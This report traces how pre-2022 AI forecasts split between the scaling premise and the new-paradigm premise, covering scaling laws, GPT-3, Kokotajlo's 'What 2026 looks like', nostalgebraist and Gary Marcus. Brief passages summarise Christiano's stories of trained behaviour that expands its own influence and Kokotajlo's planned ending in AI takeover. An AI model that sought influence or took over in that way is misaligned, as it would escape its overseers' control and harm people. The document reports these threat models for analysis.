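# Scaling Existing Deep Learning or Waiting for a New Paradigm: How the Two Premises of Pre-2022 AI Scenarios Fared

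## What scaling and a new paradigm meant to scenario writers before 2022

Before 2022, people who wrote about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed about what it would take to build machines far more capable than those they had. Some held the scaling premise, which assumed that deep learning, the dominant technique, would be enough if companies scaled it up. Others held the new-paradigm premise, which assumed that deep learning would stall until researchers added something it lacked, such as symbolic reasoning, a more brain-like design, or an idea nobody had yet had. Writers usually called the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most of the intellectual work a person can do, though their definitions varied.

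In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, the journalist Karen Hao (2020) described two theories of what AI needs. In the first, the necessary techniques already exist and only need to be scaled and assembled. In the second, AI needs "an entirely new paradigm". Hao wrote that most researchers stood somewhere in between, while OpenAI sat almost entirely at the scaling end.

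### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. These weights are the network's parameters. To train the network, a computer runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning means training networks with many layers in this way.

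Scaling means using more parameters, more data, and more training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model at the centre of the dispute, had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the best-known statement of the case for scaling. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would have needed about ten years to do this much computation.

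Nearly all of that arithmetic went into training the model to predict what came next in passages of text, mostly from the internet. Practitioners call this pretraining because developers usually train the model further afterwards. It needs no human labelling, since the right answer is already in the text.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Branwen illustrates it in bits per character, where random guessing scores 8. A model that has learned only how common each letter is scores about 5. Knowing which words exist lowers the score to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task score about 0.7. At low loss, what remains to be learned is rare and hard. For example, losing track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead adds almost nothing to a model's average loss, though any reader would notice the mistake.

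Loss turned out to fall along a smooth curve as models grew, and a formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. The one Branwen takes from the GPT-3 paper is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days. (The unit of loss here is not bits per character, so the figures do not compare with the ones above.) Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.9, wherever one starts. The returns are small and steady, and they cost ten times more at each step. The formula also covers prediction error and nothing else. Which abilities would appear at which loss was a separate question, and Branwen conceded that nobody seemed to know the answer.

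Reinforcement learning and symbolic AI also come up throughout the dispute. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used it to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Symbolic AI is the older tradition, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the machine manipulates them by logic. A rule such as "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" works for any names the first time someone runs it. A neural network has to learn the same rule from examples, and much of the dispute was about whether it ever really does.

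### From GPT-2 to the end of 2021

The models grew quickly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, traces models of the same general design from 100 million parameters to 1.5 billion with GPT-2 in 2019 and 17 billion with a Microsoft model in early 2020. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was ten times larger than the Microsoft model.

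GPT-2 wrote fluent text but was unreliable about nearly everything. In January 2020 The Next Web (2020) reported the criticisms of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading advocate of adding symbolic reasoning to neural networks. GPT-2 had given him very bad advice about swallowing hydrochloric acid. The improvement in GPT-3 that mattered to the argument was its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, Brown and colleagues found that it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with at most a few dozen, which beat every earlier system working without reference material, including ones trained specially for the task. It still did poorly at judging whether one sentence implies another.

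Branwen, who had also expected the curves to start bending before 100 billion parameters, recorded very little interest in it from researchers. In late October 2020 Branwen noted that no laboratory had yet published a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters. Several had by May 2022, but Branwen's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), still called scaling "a minority paradigm" and complained of hostility to it. Partisans like Branwen tend to feel outnumbered, but a survey supports the complaint.

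*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The results cover 327 people who had each published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with whatever compute and data might become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the widest gap in the survey between what researchers believed and what they were thought to believe. In the same survey, 51% thought that strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems, would be necessary for at least some important problems.

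Those numbers may not represent the whole field, because the respondents made up about 5% of the eligible population and were heavily weighted towards the United States. The statement about scaling was also so strong that a researcher who expected to need even one new trick would have had to reject it. Of the same respondents, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Taken together, the answers imply that at least roughly a third of the field believed neither that scaling would be enough nor that experts would have to build structure in. As Hao had reported two years earlier, much of the field held a view between these two.

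### A ladder of views

A writer's place among those in-between positions determines which later events would count for or against the writer's view. The positions form a rough scale with four levels.

The strongest version of the scaling premise relies on scale alone. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design they can enlarge more or less uniformly, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict the training data. On this view, such a design already existed in 2020.

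One rung down is scaling with ordinary improvements. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, took this position when they wrote that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and that another approach would probably have to supplement it. They suggested learning the goal from human judgements, further training by reinforcement learning, and adding images. All of these methods existed in 2020. Making them work in combination with a large language model was an engineering problem, though perhaps not an easy one. Hao's phrase about scaling and assembling fits this rung better than the top one.

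The third rung is scaling after researchers have found the right modules. Branwen calls this the weak scaling hypothesis and attributes it to DeepMind. It holds that AGI would require reproducing the abilities of a mammalian brain piece by piece, with a separate algorithm for each piece. Compute matters a great deal on this view, partly because it helps researchers find the algorithms, and each piece can be scaled up once it exists. Branwen's description of the position is clear, but it comes from an unsympathetic outsider, so it is weak evidence of what DeepMind's researchers believed.

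The bottom rung holds that a different kind of system is needed. Marcus's programme belongs here, as do proposals to start again from neuroscience and the view that the decisive insight is still missing. People on this rung could still see some use for large language models. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* restated the scaling argument before attacking it, and allowed that such models might one day serve as sub-systems in an AGI. It also predicted that bigger ones would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

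The scaling premise covers the first two rungs and the new-paradigm premise covers the fourth. The third fits neither neatly, because it combines the new-paradigm belief that something is missing with the scaling belief that size will produce most of the progress once someone finds it. Most of the later disagreement was over the border between the second and third rungs, since a new way of training a language model can look like an ordinary improvement to one reader and a missing module to another.

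### Scenarios and arguments about method

In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions from the literature on scenario planning and found that they mostly agreed that a scenario is a narrative about a possible and plausible future, and one of a set of alternatives. The strategist Herman Kahn borrowed the word from Hollywood while working at the RAND Corporation, reportedly because he liked that it emphasized making a story more than forecasting.

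Writers on AI used the word "scenario", or "vignette", somewhat more loosely. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected "concrete plausible future histories", partly to check whether abstract views about AI had any believable concrete version. Contributors shared drafts for criticism of their realism and revised them until the criticism died down. The fullest example from the period is *What 2026 looks like* (2021) by Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued in this way to 2026. The result is a single trajectory rather than a set. Other stories from the same circle described causes and consequences but gave no dates. Kokotajlo mentions those of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which also gave no durations or numbers.

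Any such story rests on a premise about method, whether or not the author states it. If each year's systems are larger versions of last year's, trained a bit differently, the author has assumed the scaling premise. In Kokotajlo's text, the premise becomes explicit once. Self-driving cars still do not work in his 2023, and people disagree about whether the current approach cannot handle the real world or the networks are merely too small. He leaves the dispute unsettled, and the story continues with larger models. A more recent collection, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, instead builds five scenarios on two declared variables, one of which is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off. A reader who rejects an assumption can see which scenarios depend on it.

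A scenario and its premise can also fail separately. Kokotajlo describes a chip shortage easing in 2024 and a new one in 2026, but being wrong about both would reveal little about neural networks. A premise can also be wrong even if the predicted systems arrive on time, because they may arrive by a route the author did not expect. Comparing a scenario's events with what happened is therefore only a first step in judging its premise.

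Many people who held the new-paradigm premise published arguments rather than scenarios. They argued that a network trained to predict text cannot acquire some ability, or that a system without some component will never be reliable. These arguments are often more precise about mechanism than scenarios are, but they seldom include a date. Kokotajlo, by contrast, predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations and that AI would match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and both predictions can be checked. An argument that deep learning lacks something essential is proved wrong only if somebody builds what it ruled out, and even then its author can question whether the builders used deep learning alone.

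Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and he invited anyone who later held that against him to produce an equally detailed one of their own from 2021. The challenge is fair, though it does not make his premise more likely to be true. A simple count of hits and misses would mislead in both directions, because scenarios accumulate errors when they contain so many checkable statements, while undated arguments look safe partly because they contain few.

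### The cut-off and the scoring date

This report counts only predictions published before 1 January 2022 as forecasts. ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that brought language models to the general public, came out in November of that year, and anyone writing about AI afterwards knew how its release had gone. Even people who followed the field closely had not expected the reaction. Branwen predicted in May 2022 that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and later marked this as the most important wrong prediction in the piece. Texts from 2022 onwards, such as the NLP survey, are used only as evidence of what people thought or what happened.

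The scoring date is 31 December 2025, so Kokotajlo's entry for 2026 is not counted. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found that prominent researchers still doubted in 2026 that scaling was enough. Some of the older texts have changed since they were first posted, and only their original wording counts as a forecast. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, for example, now includes at least one editorial note from October 2025 confirming a guess from 2020.

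## The case that bigger neural networks would be enough

The argument for scaling began as a reading of AI's history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of research that general methods able to use more and more computation had beaten the alternatives "by a large margin" (Sutton, 2019). His explanation was mostly economic. Computing power looks roughly fixed over the few years of a research project, so researchers get better results by building in what people already know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that a cruder method does better if it can use the extra computation.

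Sutton supports this with four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, from the 1970s onwards, statistical methods outperformed systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes and adopted deep networks that assume very little about images. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first, but the gains levelled off and the knowledge even hindered further progress.

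Sutton's essay is short, and he chose its examples without looking for fields where built-in knowledge had kept winning. His lesson is also looser than the scaling premise. He favours methods that improve with computation, but people had to invent those methods, and nothing in the essay implies that the ones available in 2019 would be enough. He does not mention large language models. He wanted "AI agents that can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a network that learns by imitating human writing fits that goal poorly. The essay gave advocates of scaling a general reason to bet on simple methods that can grow over clever designs.

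### Measuring the returns to size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on what growth would buy. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are the words and word fragments into which such models divide text. Nearly all of them were transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which each position in a passage can draw directly on every earlier position. The loss L followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided the other two did not hold the model back:

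L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days

Loss here is in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how one splits the text into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95.

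The compute law assumes that the developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that for every tenfold increase in compute, it was best to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links GPT-3's large size to this rule, which other researchers revised in 2022.

A less famous result supported the argument nearly as much. When the number of parameters was fixed, a network's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer one that OpenAI had used for GPT-2. If shape matters so little, a laboratory can stop looking for better shapes and spend its money on size. But the experiment mostly compared variants of a single design, so it could not rule out that a quite different design would do better.

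With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tested the power law far outside the range in which Kaplan and colleagues had fitted it. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The power law held for another factor of 100 in compute, with at most a slight deviation. Results on actual tasks improved as well. The most telling case was LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a whole paragraph to predict its last word. Other researchers had noticed that a recent doubling in model size improved results on this test by only 1.5%, and had concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 beat the previous best score by 8 percentage points with no examples in its prompt and by 18 with several. Including examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by roughly 20 points, so the ability to benefit from them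 depended on size.

Nobody had a good theory of why the curve existed, so anyone who extrapolated it in 2020 was relying on the trend having held so far. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called the reason unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local fit whose slope can differ between settings.

### What better prediction would require

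A falling loss matters only if reaching a low enough loss requires intelligence. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that it does. Branwen calls this the pretraining thesis and argues for it by following a network through the stages of its training.

A neural network trained to predict text first learns letter frequencies, then whole words. Once its spelling is mostly right, it can improve most easily by learning which words tend to appear together. In a passage that has just mentioned Jefferson, for example, a capital W probably begins "Washington". The text it generates at this stage is still nonsense. The network then starts to learn grammar and facts together, because in "Jefferson was President after" the word "after" helps to predict which name comes next.

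From here on the gains are tiny. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A network that has been choosing between "he" and "she" at random improves its average by less than 0.02 bits per character when it learns to choose correctly. Correcting errors of plot and logic gains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. On Branwen's account, the remaining gap between a good network and a person consists of everything the network still gets wrong, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in the freezer or failing to follow a dinner where a dozen people are scheming against each other. Branwen asks in what sense a machine would fail to understand if it could predict any text as well as a person can.

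The slogan "the last bits are deepest" means that a tiny average improvement can be worth a great deal if it falls in the right place. Branwen compares this to the differences between people. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and people of very different abilities do so equally well. They differ in rare choices, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

The argument so far describes a nearly perfect predictor, and a real network might never become one. It might spend its capacity on memorising, or need more text than exists. Branwen had found the thesis unconvincing for years for reasons like these. *The Scaling Hypothesis* answers them by describing a competition between memorising and computing. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to encode the procedure for addition, so early in training the stored sums are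 the easier solution. But the internet contains far more arithmetic than that, and at some point the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict it. Something similar might explain how GPT-3 picked up tasks from its prompt. When text contains enormous numbers of slightly different tasks, a general way of working out the task takes up less of the network's capacity than a separate solution for each.

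Some evidence for this came from outside language. In CoinRun and Procgen, two collections of computer-generated game levels, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. In these games, the variety and quantity of training data changed what a network learned, as well as how much. Branwen's wider explanation combined several theories that researchers still disputed, so in 2020 it was a conjecture with some suggestive examples.

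The strong scaling hypothesis combines the pretraining thesis with the scaling laws. Branwen thought brains supported it, since a human brain looks much like an enlarged primate brain. Scaling also looked affordable. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million and that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little by the standards of large scientific projects.

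### From a loss of 1.73 to a loss of 1.24

The formula fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller siblings made it possible to forecast the loss of a much larger model. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so

L = 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73

With 1,000 times the compute, C becomes 3,640,000, and

L = 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 2.57 × 0.484 ≈ 1.24

This is a 28% reduction. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares it with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which it describes as a halving from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asks what another 30% reduction would achieve if the last 50% achieved so much.

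That comparison mixes units, giving GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3's was about a quarter lower. The correction helps Branwen's case, because under the formula a thousandfold increase in compute would have reduced the loss by about the same fraction as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had so impressed Branwen.

Human performance was much further off. Branwen guessed from a patchy set of benchmarks that a person's loss would be about half of GPT-3's, or 0.86. The formula implied that reaching this loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would reach that level in 2027. If developers instead waited while the cost of a given performance halved every 16 months, the training run would cost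 about $1 billion in 2038. Branwen called this extrapolation irresponsible.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own laws contradict each other at large scale, which was a reason to doubt that the trend would continue so far. Their recipe for spending compute increases the amount of training text only slowly, and the data law limits how low the loss can go with that much text. Eventually the compute law predicts a loss below that limit. The two predictions cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, and the laws have to fail there or earlier, though the estimate of the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that compute, and Branwen's thousandfold increase would require about 360 times as much compute as the crossing point.

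Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that the crossing marks the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3's loss of 1.73, measured on somewhat different text, was close to the loss at that point, yet no one considered GPT-3 a nearly perfect model of human writing. Either the conjecture was wrong or the last few hundredths of a nat represent a great deal of the information in text.

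Nobody could work out from these numbers what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do. Loss is an average over every token, and two models can have the same average while failing at different things. If one token in 10,000 depends on working out which of two people a pronoun refers to, a model that goes from guessing at random on those tokens to getting them all right lowers its average loss by about 0.00007 nats. That is less than a tenth of the reduction from 1% more compute at GPT-3's scale, which is about 0.0008. A model could therefore gain the entire ability without a visible change in the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to the economy, whose smooth overall growth gives no indication of the particular inventions behind it.

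Branwen looked at the graphs for individual tests and guessed that models would beat many of them by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, which tests common sense with ambiguous pronouns. But *The Scaling Hypothesis* records that by December 2020 almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have. So people who wanted to describe a future built on scaling had to decide for themselves what such models could do.

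### Futures that needed no new idea

Paul Christiano had named the assumption in 2016. He called a system "prosaic" AGI if it could match human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, and he expected it to learn mainly by reinforcement. At the time he claimed only that the chance of building one was above 10%. One of his reasons, given more than two years before Sutton's essay, was that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He treated prosaic AI more as a planning assumption than as a forecast. Researchers could already write code that might become such a system with enough compute and adjustment, so he thought they had no excuse to delay work on its safety until somebody understood intelligence better. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model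 alignment team (Filan, 2021).

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagined how a world with such systems might go wrong. In his first story, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and a slow catastrophe follows. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, until they dominate a system and it suddenly breaks down. Christiano offered these stories as a more realistic alternative to the familiar picture of a powerful, malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. In both, the damage comes from ordinary training and doesn't depend on a new insight.

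In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supplied the kind of numbers that Christiano's stories lacked. In a draft forecast, she used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the day. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets. This approach treats the date mainly as a matter of cost. Anyone who thought an essential idea was missing would have had to add an unknown delay for finding it.

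Kokotajlo based his costs on Cotra's. In the 2025 entry of *What 2026 looks like*, training a giant model takes a tenth of the compute it would have taken in 2020, because training data is better selected, and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. He said he had assumed about 50% faster near-term progress on hardware prices and algorithms than Cotra had, and slightly less willingness to spend.

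Most of the rest of Kokotajlo's story concerns society, but it also makes claims about method, starting with 2022. In that year OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have transformers of about GPT-3's size that learn from images and video as well as text, and perhaps from audio. The companies usually fine-tune them (train them further on narrower material) to answer questions correctly or act as chatbots. Programmers also begin to build what Kokotajlo calls bureaucracies, which divide a job among many calls to a model, each with its own prompt, but these are not yet very useful. A small bureaucracy might search for a USB stick, compare prices and buy it, while a larger one takes the user's instruction and passes it down.

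In *What 2026 looks like*, the biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, take a year to train and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Going further looks hard, and nobody does in 2024. Companies instead spend their money on fine-tuning and on distilling, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The scenario's obstacle is familiar to people who doubted language models, namely that a single pass through the network resembles a snap judgement. Some bureaucracies get around this by having the model write notes to itself, so that each pass continues from the last, but the notes tend to drift into gibberish. For most tasks, nobody can get a bureaucracy to perform acceptably every time.

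In Kokotajlo's scenario, developers overcome this obstacle in 2025 through training. They take a giant pretrained model, make "some tweaks to the architecture", place it inside a larger system with other learned parts, and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. The first success is at Diplomacy, where the system practises against large numbers of people so that it does not adapt only to other machines. Making models bigger is no longer fashionable. Developers compete instead to make models run longer before they answer, and to train bureaucracies that generalise to new problems. In 2026 the same method, with bigger models and longer training on more games, produces assistants that work for serious economic tasks. Kokotajlo writes that "it just took bigger and more advanced models" to do what people in 2021 had dreamed of doing with GPT-3.

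Kokotajlo's scenario is not quite consistent about model size. The largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and do not grow substantially in 2024, yet by 2025 they have had trillions for some time. The scenario is otherwise clear enough to place on the ladder of views as scaling with ordinary improvements. It departs from scale alone fairly early, since enlarging the model achieves little between 2023 and the success at Diplomacy. A sceptic could fairly say that the architectural tweaks of 2025 amount to an unacknowledged breakthrough, but transformers, prompts and reinforcement learning all existed when Kokotajlo wrote, and in his scenario combining them takes several years of tinkering.

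In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, he explained that his unfinished entry for 2027 ended in AI takeover. He challenged readers to name an ability needed for takeover that the systems in his story did not already show in some weak form.

### Whether larger models would be any smarter

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist agreed with most of the case for scaling and thought it failed at one step. *larger language models may disappoint you*, written in July 2021 and published unfinished that November, breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

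1. More compute and data will go on lowering the loss, with no new concept required.
2. The loss could keep falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that had reached that point would possess a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. The loss falls fast enough, at sizes people can afford, to make models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepted everything except the fourth claim. The objection turns Branwen's slogan around. If most of what people mean by intelligence sits in the last sliver of loss, and every factor of ten in compute buys only a small reduction, the useful part of the curve may lie a hundred factors of ten away. The enthusiasts' only evidence that it was nearer was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, so much of the draft asks whether it really was.

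One reason for doubt was that, on most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. nostalgebraist thought that either prompting badly understated what GPT-3 could do, or making the network 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence. The draft favours tests that give a system a reason to show an ability, as an experimenter does by putting food at the end of a maze. A language model is trained to predict how a text continues, including any mistakes, so a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt looked like the work of someone who would get it wrong.

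The same ambiguity affected GPT-3's most celebrated result. Nobody can learn French from a few dozen sentence pairs, so the examples in a translation prompt cannot have taught the model French. *larger language models may disappoint you* relies on experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, who found that without examples GPT-3 often didn't attempt the translation and printed a blank line or more French instead. When it did attempt one, it seemed to do about as well as it did with examples. On this reading, GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples mostly served to indicate that the user wanted a translation. The GPT-3 paper had presented its results as a growing ability to learn new tasks, but they at least partly reflected a growing ability to guess what the user meant.

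nostalgebraist also had a positive account of what scale does. The training objective penalises a model most for its worst predictions, so extra capacity goes first to whatever it does worst. Abilities should therefore emerge early, in a poor form, and improve gradually together. A blog-writing program that nostalgebraist had moved from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion, in three steps, did seem somewhat better by the end, but no single step had added anything that its owner could name. The failures became rarer without becoming more sensible. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film kills Dumbledore, has him alive in the hospital wing shortly afterwards, and breaks off into a cheerful review. GPT-4 would do this less often, nostalgebraist predicted, but it would still do it. Larger models would have a great effect on the world and yet be banal,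 automating routine work with language that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3. They would produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it".

Part of the reply came from nostalgebraist, who added notes to the draft before publishing it. In the July text, nostalgebraist had written that it was very hard to find abilities that appear suddenly at a certain scale, and that GPT-3's arithmetic was the one known exception. By November nostalgebraist had learned of BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. Its organisers had presented preliminary results in May 2021, including two tasks on which performance rose smoothly and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters. The average over all tasks also began to rise faster at about that size, although that average depends on which tasks are included. A reader later commented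 on *larger language models may disappoint you* that PaLM, a 2022 Google model with roughly 500 billion parameters, showed jumps on about a quarter of the BIG-Bench tasks.

The comparison with BERT can be answered too. BERT needed separate training for each task, and Brown and colleagues set out to remove that requirement because many useful tasks have no large set of labelled examples. Matching several specialist models with one model and a few lines of instruction is a real gain, even if each specialist is small. But the gain is in breadth and convenience, and the GPT-3 paper had less to offer on nostalgebraist's question, which was about depth.

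A further reply is that steady improvement can matter a great deal even if abilities never jump, because most valuable work takes many steps in a row. A model that makes a fatal error in one sentence out of 20 will get through 50 sentences cleanly about 8% of the time. If the rate falls to one in 200, it will succeed about 78% of the time. Someone reading individual sentences would see the same senseless mistakes, only less often, but a task that needs all 50 sentences to be right would go from usually failing to usually succeeding. nostalgebraist could therefore have been correct that models improve only by failing less often, and still have underestimated how much more they would be able to do.

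## The case that neural networks had to be joined to symbolic reasoning

nostalgebraist doubted that larger language models would be much smarter, but proposed nothing to replace them. Gary Marcus did. He had argued since the 1990s that networks which learn from examples have no dependable way of handling abstract rules, and he wanted engineers to join them to the symbolic methods on which ordinary software runs. He made this case most fully in February 2020, three months before GPT-3, in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020).

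Marcus's goal was somewhat less ambitious than AGI. He wanted "robust" AI that people could rely on to apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems, much as they would expect an ordinary adult to. A system could do many remarkable things and still not meet this standard if nobody could predict when it would fail.

### A network that could not copy

Marcus kept returning to an experiment he had first run in 1997, in which he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers. In the version he gave in 2020, the training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. A person quickly sees that the rule is to repeat the input, or f(x) = x. The network correctly returns 1110, 1100 and 0110, which were not in its training examples, but when given 1111 it returns 1110.

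All the training numbers are even, so in binary they end in 0. The unit that produces the last digit of the output therefore learns to give 0 whatever the other digits are. Training also cannot teach the network how to respond to an input that ends in 1. It adjusts the weights leading from an input in proportion to that input's value, and the last input is always 0, so the weights leading from it never change. The network ends up copying the first three digits and writing a 0 after them. Marcus got the same result with more units or more layers.

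A one-line program does not have this problem, just as a rule about grandparents works for any names. Marcus attributed the difference to four features of nearly all software: variables, instances, bindings and operations. In y = x + 2, x is a variable, addition is the operation, and a program can bind x to an instance such as 12. Marcus called this machinery symbol manipulation and thought that people have it too. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta". After two minutes, the infants could recognise the pattern in entirely new syllables.

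The network's failure is limited evidence that neural networks need symbols. "Copy everything" and "copy three digits and write 0" fit the training examples equally well. People prefer the first rule because they assume that every digit works alike, and the network lacked that assumption. Designers can sometimes build such an assumption into a network without adding symbols. Marcus himself praised convolution, a way of wiring image networks so that they treat an object the same wherever it appears. His 1997 networks also had only three layers and were far simpler than a transformer, so their results could not settle whether modern systems had the same weakness.

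Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that neural networks had to be joined to symbolic reasoning. He listed ten problems with deep learning, including that it needed enormous amounts of data, transferred little from one task to another, handled nested clauses badly, could not tell causes from correlations, and was easy to fool. He saw many of these as extensions of the copying problem, in that networks interpolated well between examples they had seen but could not extrapolate beyond them. For example, a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. When other researchers inserted distracting sentences into passages that sixteen systems had to answer questions about, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

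In the same paper, Marcus acknowledged that a world with infinite data and computing power might have little need for any other technique. His objection therefore depends partly on the amount of training data. If a network fails only on cases unlike its training examples, training it on a large share of everything people have written should leave fewer such cases. By 2020 he argued that the world is too complex for any amount of data to cover.

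### Dry cleaning and frogs

Marcus also tested GPT-2, a more modern system. In one prompt, the speaker had left some clothes at the dry cleaner's the day before, had not yet collected them, and asked where they were. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 had to complete a sentence giving the new number. It wrote "seventeen" instead of seven.

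Both answers are of the right kind, since one is a place and the other a number. Marcus took this as a sign that GPT-2 had learned which sorts of words tend to follow which, but did not track where the clothes were or how many frogs remained. He called it "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas". He described this kind of intelligence as pointillistic, meaning that it works in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look similar. When he asked about breaking a glass bottle of water, the water flowed out in some of GPT-2's answers and "roll[ed]" in others.

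Marcus's strongest and most central claim, by his own account, was that AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2" unless they hold detailed, structured internal models of the outside world, reason over those models and draw on substantial knowledge of how things behave. Without these, they would get some things right by drawing on vast stores of correlations, but they would not understand what was going on, and nobody could rely on them in circumstances unlike those in their training.

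Marcus's central claim was that AI needs internal models. He argued separately that it needs symbols, because he thought no other known machinery could handle abstract knowledge reliably. Someone could therefore accept the first claim and still expect a large enough network to develop internal models, as Branwen's pretraining thesis implies. Marcus rejected that idea, writing that to expect models and reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". He gave one example of more text failing to help, which is not enough to show a trend. Google trained its chatbot Meena on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, but in one conversation it named the same band as both its favourite and its least favourite.

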